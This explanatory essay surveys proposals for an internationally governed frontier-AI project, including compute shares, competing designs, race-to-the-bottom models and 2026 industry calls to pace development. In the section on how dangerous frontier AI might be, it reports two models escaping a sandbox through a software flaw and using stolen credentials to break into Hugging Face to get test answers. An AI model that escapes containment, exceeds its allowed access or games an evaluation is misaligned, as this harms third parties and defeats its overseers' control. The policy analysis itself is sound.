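# A joint international project for frontier AI: safety oversight and the division of votes

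## What a joint international AI project would be

A joint international AI project, or hub for short, would be one organisation, owned and governed by many countries, that carries out the most powerful AI research. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, now do that research in competition with one another. In recent years researchers, politicians and policy institutes have proposed moving some or all of it into a joint project, usually called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. No hub exists as of December 2026, and the people who have proposed one disagree about nearly every part of its design.

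The research concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several companies developing it aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work. Some look beyond that to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The more drastic hub proposals make sense only if AGI or superintelligence is coming. Supporters of the milder ones, including the European plans, would want them anyway as industrial policy.

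### What it takes to train a frontier model

An AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and changes them a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a vast body of text. Later stages reward it for good answers and for finishing tasks. Every change takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP (single operations, such as one multiplication), and the computing power that performs it is called compute. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a European think tank, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the largest training run of 2023 took about 10 billion times as much arithmetic as the largest of 2010. A developer with more compute can train a bigger model on more data, run more experiments at once and generate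 more artificial training data.

The chips that do this work sit together in clusters. In March 2025 the leading cluster, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 households. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 clusters, which also found that the cost and power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. If that trend has held for the 21 months since, the leading cluster of December 2026 has hardware worth about $24 billion (7 × 2^1.75) and draws about a gigawatt. This is only an extrapolation, but it is plausible given the world's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI, puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

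A newcomer needs more than money to develop frontier AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and chips from one American designer, Nvidia, make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Few researchers know how to run a large training project, and Juijn and colleagues described companies such as Google DeepMind attracting them with millions of dollars in equity. These companies also keep much of their know-how secret.

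A frontier model is expensive to build, but the advantage it gives is easily lost. Its weights are a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without needing the cluster, the researchers or the years of failed experiments. The lead also fades quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An organisation that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep paying for ever larger runs, while last year's frontier models became affordable to many others.

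### Who has the compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the United States at about 75% of the total performance of the machines in its dataset in early 2025, and China at 15%. Europe had 6–7% at about that time. Newer figures look similar for the United States and lower for China and Europe. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes roughly 5% for Europe in 2026.

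The change from 15% to 10% can't be read as a clean decline because the two figures measure different things. The older one covers a sample of large clusters, and the newer one counts chips by the country where they arrived. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead, and reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading chips' computing power at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which supplied about a third of all the compute in China by Epoch AI's median estimate.

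Companies matter as much as countries here. By Epoch AI's count, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that joined a hub would have to buy or rent that compute, or compel its owners to provide it.

If every country except the United States and China pooled all the computing capacity it hosts, the October 2026 shares, taken at face value, would give them about 18% of the world total. That is a quarter of the American amount, and American cloud companies own part of it. A hub without either giant would therefore start far behind, and one that included the United States would depend on a single member for most of its machines. Much of the argument about hubs is about this imbalance, which leaves three groups of countries with different interests. A few large contributors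 would supply most of the money, chips and researchers. Middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan or South Korea have real AI resources but cannot sustain frontier development alone. Most countries have little AI capacity and could neither build frontier AI nor take a large stake in a hub.

### Four questions that define a hub

A hub in the full sense would be a single internationally governed project that carries out the most powerful AI research, at one or more sites. Four things determine whether a proposal fits this description and what sort of hub it would create.

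Members of a joint project could pool money, compute, researchers and secrets. Money is the easiest, since governments already pay into many kinds of joint bodies, but a project that pooled only money would be a fund. Compute is harder because the chips sit on some country's territory, where someone can switch them off. Researchers have to leave well-paid jobs or split their time. Secrets are the hardest, because a company or state that shares its training methods and model weights cannot take them back if the partnership fails. Pooling them requires the kind of trust and security clearances that normally go with a military alliance.

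Exclusivity is a rule that frontier development above some limit may happen only inside the hub or with its permission. Without such a rule, the hub would join the present open competition, in which companies and states each decide their own pace and safety spending. The hub might behave well, but its rivals would have no duty to slow down for it. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would adopt the strictest form of this rule, forbidding advanced AI development everywhere else.

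The hub's own staff could build the models, or companies could build them under contract. If the organisation only studied models that others had built, it would be a hub for safety research and not for frontier AI.

Designs for a joint AI project differ in who decides what to train, when to stop, and who may use the result. CERN gives each member state one vote, while the proposed "Intelsat for AGI", named after a satellite organisation, would tie votes to investment. Other designs give much of the daily control to directors or expert boards.

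The answers constrain each other. An exclusive hub has to include or coerce every country that could otherwise build frontier AI, and a country that supplies most of the compute is unlikely to accept the same say as a country that supplies none. The division of votes matters less in a hub that pools only money and bans nothing, because a member that loses a vote can continue its own AI work as before.

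### One name, several designs

CERN offers almost no guidance on exclusivity and secrets, the two contentious points in AI proposals. It opened in 1954 to give European physicists machines that no single country could afford, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, still describes its main function that way. Member states pay for it, and each sends two delegates to its council but has a single vote there. A simple majority usually decides. Scientists from hundreds of universities helped build its largest machine over about a decade. Members can still run their own physics laboratories. CERN can also publish its discoveries, because particle physics has no equivalent of model weights, and a discovery about the Higgs boson gives nobody a weapon or a product.

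People use the name "CERN for AI" to mean different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes four versions. One would simply supply computing resources to any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models itself, safely and for broadly shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would work on understanding and controlling how AI systems behave. Only the frontier version is a hub in the full sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares models with other names, including an American "Manhattan project" and an "Intelsat for AI", with an arrangement in which companies continue to build AI and people around the world can invest in them.

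RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (August 2025) reviews CERN's history, finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of an AI counterpart, and sorts the competing visions into five concepts. To judge what each might be worth, it proposes using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing whether an industry is worth entering. The five forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers.

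A hub that trained frontier models would buy from suppliers with enormous bargaining power, since one foundry makes nearly all the chips. It would compete with companies that spend far more than any government has offered, and its members could always use commercial models instead. A hub for safety research would face much less rivalry, because private firms have weak incentives to supply knowledge that benefits everyone. But it would have trouble with different suppliers, the companies that own the models it needs to study. An exclusivity rule would outlaw the training hub's rivals and substitutes, so it can be seen as partly a solution to a commercial problem, whatever its effect on safety.

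Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, worked out two designs in enough detail to test. One of them, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it. They picture it as a partnership of governments and companies, like the vaccine alliance Gavi, and say it might buy access from existing developers instead of training its own models. They suggest it could serve societies that commercial AI neglects by offering suitable languages, fair prices and help with infrastructure. More speculatively, it could put powerful AI in the hands of a broad and legitimate coalition, and offer membership as a reward to countries that accept safety rules or limits on military AI.

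Both purposes conflict with safety for the same reason. To be useful, the Collaborative has to share powerful general-purpose technology, and the more it shares, the harder it is to stop dangerous uses or the model weights from spreading. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use the technology in non-peaceful ways, or requiring members to join a safety regime. Either step would make the membership smaller or more selective than the Collaborative's purpose calls for. Ho and colleagues also doubt the development case, since a country without reliable electricity or trained staff gains little from access to a model.

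The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would be organized more like CERN, but its work would be less like a hub's. It would gather leading researchers, give them large amounts of compute, and have them work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Companies would provide the models by agreement, but they have little reason to let outsiders near their most valuable asset, which a researcher with deep access might copy. Ho and colleagues point out that testing what a model can do often requires only the ability to query it, while research into its inner workings requires the weights, though an older model may be enough. The Chatham House paper examines a similar safety laboratory and raises the concern that it would always be behind the companies it studied, which would make it hard to recruit researchers. Both papers also suggest that safety research may go better next to the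 people building the systems, in which case moving the researchers out would be a loss.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about joint development in general. They matched eight possible international functions against four goals. Building frontier AI together got a "maybe" for spreading technology, safe development and easing geopolitical risk, and did not get a "yes" for any goal. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips got a "yes" for easing geopolitical risk.

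### The European plans

The plan with the most institutional detail comes from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the report by Juijn and colleagues. That 2024 report proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, one central site for researchers and one to five sites for compute. *Building CERN for AI*, the blueprint that followed in 2025, sets a mission of trustworthy general-purpose AI and splits the work into two tracks. In one, programme directors with wide freedom fund outside teams, a method taken from ARPA, the American defence research agency. In the other, in-house teams handle work that needs close collaboration or tight security.

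Member countries would keep ultimate control through a representative board. There would also be two independent expert boards, one overseeing the mission and the other the scaling and release of systems. The founding members would be the EU, its neighbours in the European Economic Area, and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Others might join later in tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests a shareholder system that pays members dividends from commercial models.

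The plan aims to give Europe a competitor in the race that could "one day responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" while helping European industry from the start. It contains no ban on anyone. Whether the planned funding is enough to push that envelope is doubtful, since about €10–12 billion a year is roughly 1% of current annual global investment in AI. The blueprint responds that the best-funded developers do not always win, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well with comparatively few resources. There is some support for this: Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, matched it on several benchmarks through better selection of training data. But matching an existing model with few resources is easier than building the next one first, which a hub meant to set the pace for safety would need to do.

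The European Commission uses the phrase more loosely. In 2024 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". By February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the idea had turned into "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reported that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might have no part in the project. A Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic. A Science|Business viewpoint article, *The European Commission is playing with words*, objected that CERN's founders had pooled their resources under a binding treaty. The objection seems fair. Data centres that researchers and firms can use are useful, but they don't settle who trains the frontier models or who controls them.

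Other proposals use the same terms for projects that are more ambitious or have different members. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Brundage proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of middle powers. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited countries including India, Brazil and Canada to pool computing power and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

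### What a hub is not

The same debates also cover other kinds of institution. A standards body writes rules for developers and helps governments apply them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel, but it doesn't train models. An inspectorate checks whether developers follow the rules. Ho and colleagues describe inspection ranging from countries reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to outsiders detecting and inspecting large data centres, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. They would give both standard-setting and inspection to a single Advanced AI Governance Organization, separate from the Collaborative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes inspection, a non-proliferation treaty and an American-led partnership that would develop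 AI.

An exclusive hub needs something like an inspectorate, because a ban on outside development does little if nobody looks for violations. An inspectorate can also exist without a hub, and some people would prefer that.

A shared computing centre gives its users machine time, and they keep their own ideas, models and plans. Europe already has one in EuroHPC, a network of public supercomputers. In 2024 its eight machines held about 32,000 AI chips, most of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. More chips would make EuroHPC a better computing centre but would not give it any say over which frontier models its members train.

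The table sets the main designs side by side, with CERN for comparison.

| Design | What members pool | Ban on outside work | Who builds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (particle physics) | Money, equipment, scientists | No | Staff and visiting scientists | Member states, one vote each |
| European Commission's gigafactories | Money for data centres | No | Whoever uses the machines | EU bodies and their partners |
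| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Compute, researchers, access to companies' models | No | Companies; the project studies their models | Left open; governments need not run it |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Money, and technology from companies | No, though members may have to accept safety rules | Companies under contract, or the Collaborative | Left open; a public-private partnership |
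| European blueprint (Centre for Future Generations) | Money, compute, researchers | No | In-house teams and outside teams it funds | Member countries, with two expert boards |
| MAGIC | Money, researchers, frontier development itself | Yes, worldwide | The consortium | Member states |

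## The case for controlled development over open competition

The argument for moving frontier AI out of open competition and into a hub has four premises:

1. Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, because people lose control of it or because someone misuses it.
2. Competition makes developers accept more risk than they would choose alone.
3. A single project with a long lead would spend that lead on safety.
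4. The world would gain more from this than it would lose by giving up competition.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should prefer a hub to open competition, though perhaps not to alternatives such as a verified slowdown among many separate projects. The claim about competition has the strongest evidence, and there is much less evidence that a hub would use its lead well. How a hub compares with competition depends on which kind of disaster one fears most.

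### How dangerous frontier AI might be

Developers lose control of an AI system when it does things they never intended and they cannot stop it. Something like this happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

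The same skills are useful to people with bad intentions. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A criminal with this kind of model would need far less expertise to exploit such flaws.

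Any link from stolen test answers to a catastrophe still rests on forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Estimates for worse outcomes vary widely. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 25% as a lower case. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing pessimist, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and a chance above 90%, in a remark quoted by the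 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). These are all judgments, since there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate from.

Some researchers reject the assumptions behind the high numbers. In 2025 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, called the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and expected people and organisations to stay in control of AI as they did with electricity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more to those worried about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they report that, in their own tests, frontier agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

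The argument for a hub doesn't need the 75% figure. Even a few per cent chance of losing civilisation would justify a great deal of precaution. The size of the chance still matters, though, because a hub brings dangers of its own, and someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should be much less willing to accept them than someone who puts it at 50%.

### The race model

Competition can add to the risk even though nobody wants to cause a disaster that would also destroy them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic explanation, using a small mathematical model.

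In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, while differences in safety level matter more when µ is small.

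Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.9 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 of risk, so it loses 0.005. The cut therefore benefits the team overall. The same is true for the other team, and both benefit from further cuts until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are each 0.005. This point is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

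At that point the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half the 0.5 each would have had if both had kept to total safety. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, the general formula for *n* teams is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for µ = 1.

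| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity generally increase the risk of disaster. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking big risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is very few if the runner-up is close behind. More rivals can reduce the risk in one case, when talent matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and with more teams it becomes unlikely that all of them are weak. With µ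 = 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams into joint projects, which a hub would do on a larger scale. But a merger might not reduce the risk if it leaves two blocs that are more hostile to each other than before. In the table, five mildly hostile teams that can see each other's progress run a 67% risk, and so do two bitterly hostile ones.

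The model also assumes that precautions always work and that their only drawback is slower development, so a team with no rivals would choose total safety. This makes the model useful for showing the effect of rivalry, but it is not evidence that a real monopoly would be careful.

### Newer models of the race

Gan models a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much compute each company could use to make models more capable, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

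Most of the benefit of controlled development comes from the extra time it allows. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects every later model, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each dangerous level. Extra safety research without a slower pace does much less. Making every company put a quarter of its compute into safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only to about 54%.

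The companies are unlikely to slow down on their own because each bears only part of the hazard that its speed creates and each gains commercially from arriving first. Gan calculates that, at the racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The companies' impatience and their neglect of the harm to each other could explain passing up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest for first place must account for the rest.

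Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research and fitted the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the exercise does not measure how strong the contest is. The 75% is also an input. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the fit fails. The exercise does show that, on pessimistic but coherent assumptions, ordinary commercial motives can produce a pace that is terrible for the companies themselves.

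Racing isn't inevitable in theory. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all favour slowing down together. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh also find restraint harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information, probably because their race happens only once. When rivals interact repeatedly, each can respond if the other speeds up, but only if it can see the change.

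*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic and disputes the idea that the prospect of a big enough disaster will frighten everyone into waiting. A disaster would harm winner and loser alike, so a developer faces that harm whether or not it is the one that rushes. If a reckless rival will go ahead anyway, a larger disaster does not make waiting more attractive. The disagreement between the two papers seems to depend on whether a developer believes that its own restraint will change what the others do.

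### What developers said in 2026

For years Anthropic's answer to the race problem was a "race to the top", in which careful companies would show that they could succeed commercially and rivals would then compete on safety. The idea is reasonable, since customers don't want unreliable products and a company whose model enables a serious cyberattack could face enormous liability. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that investing in safety was not enough and that developers also had to slow capability improvements.

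Many people inside the industry have said that no company could slow down alone. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, the first frontier developer to do so according to Axios. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by 1,224 employees of frontier companies, followed on 28 July. It said that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

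The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. According to a count reproduced by Mowshowitz, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. This was a minority view measured by signatures, though a much larger share of the senior researchers signed.

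Over the summer, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, Semafor reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the release of Amodei's essay on 12 September. The legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had already called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026).

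These statements come from people in a position to know, and they match the models. But they are also convenient, since a company would say it was willing to slow down if its competitors did, whether or not it meant it. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports the investor Michael Burry's argument that incumbents gain from slowing down when competitors are catching up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said more bluntly that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

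Sacks is partly right. OpenAI did pause its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, as Altman said, so a company can stop for a while without anybody's permission. But that may not help much. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in late September, also falls short of such a rule. It commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

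### Whether a hub would spend its lead on safety

A hub would supposedly fix this by having no close rival. Brundage argues that a project far ahead of everyone else can take its time when safety requires it, because small projects cannot catch up even if they ignore safety completely. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the result "breathing space". He thinks that breaks of only a few months would be very valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A monopoly could also favour helpful uses over military ones, and would find it easier to protect its model weights.

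Yet both of them expect their hubs to speed up capabilities at some stage.

In Brundage's plan the acceleration comes late. The members first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety research and agree on a plan for scaling up, including how much risk to accept. Only then do they pool what they have to build systems well beyond human intelligence. Capabilities would jump at this point, partly because compute that had been running automated safety research could go to training and capability research. Pooling would also allow much larger projects, since no single company has anything like a majority of the relevant compute. It would combine knowledge as well, because companies often surprise each other with new results, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. Brundage accepts the jump because the groundwork on security and safety would already be in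 place. He even suspects that a relatively reckless version of this step would be safer than the present course.

MacAskill's hub would accelerate sooner. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and governments would help by committing to buy chips far in advance and clearing the way for power plants. The purpose is to be decisively ahead, so that the project can go slowly at the crucial points, and to make it attractive for companies to work for. The window for this might be short. On current trends, he writes, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it may be politically impossible to spend ten times that on one project. He would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for developers who can stop and start. (His AGI must also do the work more cheaply than human experts.)

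The value of this trade depends on the size of the lead it provides, which a rough calculation suggests is modest. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency gains multiply what a given amount of compute can do by about 3.2 each year. With spending on the leading clusters also doubling each year, outsiders' effective compute would grow about 6.4-fold a year (3.2 × 2). A hub that trained a model with three times as much compute as anyone else and then stopped would lose its lead in about seven months. With ten times as much, it would have about 15 months.

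A fifteen-month lead would be useful, since Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead falls short of that, and both are far below the 51 extra months under Gan's common rule. The lead could also be longer or shorter than estimated. Better secrecy would lengthen it, because outsiders would miss the hub's discoveries. Theft of the weights would end it immediately, and AI that automates AI research would shorten all these periods. Brundage concedes that the quality of the outside competition limits how long a hub could slow down. A compute lead alone is therefore a weak substitute for rules that bind the rivals, so most serious versions of the argument include some form of exclusivity.

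A hub with a lead might be willing to use it to slow down, partly because it would answer to more of the people it endangers. Gan's common rule maximises only the companies' payoffs and leaves out losses to everyone else, whereas a board of many governments would have to consider their own citizens. But governments also want growth, tax revenue and military advantage. If members own shares and draw profits, as MacAskill proposes, they would have a further reason to want products sooner. Members might also suspect each other of running secret projects, and Brundage worries that a country with such a project could use its vote to slow the hub down while it catches up. Bringing rivals into one project would probably not remove all of this pressure.

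It is plausible but unproven that a hub would use its lead to work on safety. It probably would if its charter required this, for instance by mandating agreed safety tests before each increase in scale, but it is doubtful that a hub would do so merely because it had the opportunity.

### What open competition offers

Defenders of open competition can accept all of this and still argue that giving up competition has greater drawbacks than the hub's backers admit.

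One drawback of controlled development is that a single programme with a single plan will miss ideas that several companies trying different approaches would find. Supporters of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, made this case in an open letter in the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the letter appeals to the long tradition of building on other people's technology, which drove innovation in open-source software. MacAskill himself lists reduced innovation and bureaucracy among the disadvantages of a hub. Brundage accepts that a hub could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. His remedies are to leave to private firms whatever they do better, such as making chips, and to plan early for how to wind the project up if it fails.

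Slower innovation also harms people. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI could bring such cures forward, people who could have been saved die in every year of delay, even if nobody can identify them. This objection applies more strongly to a general slowdown than to the hubs that MacAskill and Brundage describe, which might reach AGI sooner.

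Rivals also check each other. They test each other's claims, hire each other's disaffected staff and have an incentive to publicise each other's failures. In the OpenAI incident, an outside company with its own security team and interests noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police. A hub could copy some of this. Brundage wants experts from different companies to attack each other's systems before anyone scales them up, something they rarely do now. But colleagues under one management may be more reluctant than competitors to embarrass each other.

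Finally, one project is a single point of failure. If its managers choose the wrong approach to alignment, no other project will be trying a better one. Anyone who steals its weights gets the best model in the world, and anyone who captures its leadership gets even more. Altman describes the right course as a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting too much power collect in one company, person or country. Microsoft's Satya Nadella objected to a handful of companies controlling AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust the company currently winning the race to set the pace.

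The strength of the single-point argument depends on the kind of disaster. If one escaped superintelligence would be an irreversible catastrophe, every extra developer adds another chance of it. Suppose five developers each carry an independent 5% risk of losing control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so a hub would be safer even at a 20% risk, four times that of any one developer. (The combined risk would be lower if the five shared methods and tended to succeed or fail together.) But many failures would be recoverable in a world with several strong developers, and some of these would be much harder to correct with a single hub. A model with a hidden bias, a security hole or a bad owner does less damage when people can switch to another one.

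Gan's model offers a more unexpected argument for openness. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance everyone's frontier, so each would bear all the hazard it added, and the companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a hub. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies hold things back and that foreign rivals read what they publish. The model also leaves out the misuse risk of publishing dangerous capabilities, because the catastrophe it considers is misaligned AI escaping control. Someone mainly worried about engineered pandemics should therefore give the result little weight.

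Kapoor and colleagues have the most developed alternative to control. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do, so they want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They argue that the neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb attacks, accidents and upheaval. For cyberattacks, that would mean finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. For engineered diseases, it could mean physical defences that work against any pathogen. They also think the main limit on how fast AI transforms society is how fast people and organisations change, which would leave institutions time to adapt.

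Resilience has a large advantage over a hub because it helps no matter who builds the dangerous system, including a secret project outside any treaty. It also doesn't create a powerful new institution that might go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because of harms such as inequality.

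Resilience takes time to build. Hospitals and power companies replace their software slowly, and AI capabilities currently advance much faster. Resilience also does little against a system that is far more capable than everyone defending against it. The two camps could agree more than they usually do about pace. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, and Altman gave letting society "harden" as a reason for pacing. They still disagree about whether anything short of central control would be enough if AI research automated itself and progress became explosive. Someone who thinks that unlikely has good reason to prefer competition plus resilience, but resilience will seem too slow to anyone who expects it within a few years.

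### The argument about China

The US government's objection is simpler, that controls could hand China the lead. President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots he would rather they were American, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The concern is serious, because if AI gives its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, a country that slows down puts itself at the mercy of one that doesn't. Beijing has rejected calls to slow down as an American attempt to lock in dominance. Money is also at stake, since Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the AI story.

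One reply is that winning only helps if the winner stays in control. Cruz's remark makes sense for weapons that obey their government, but a system that has escaped its developers is not American in any useful sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other.

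The dilemma may be less severe than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country that loses a safe race as keeping part of the prize, so the payoff for coming second is 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When *W* is small or racing is very dangerous, a moratorium can be in each country's own interest. Leaders who believe that *W* is close to 1, as Trump's slogan implies, will race.

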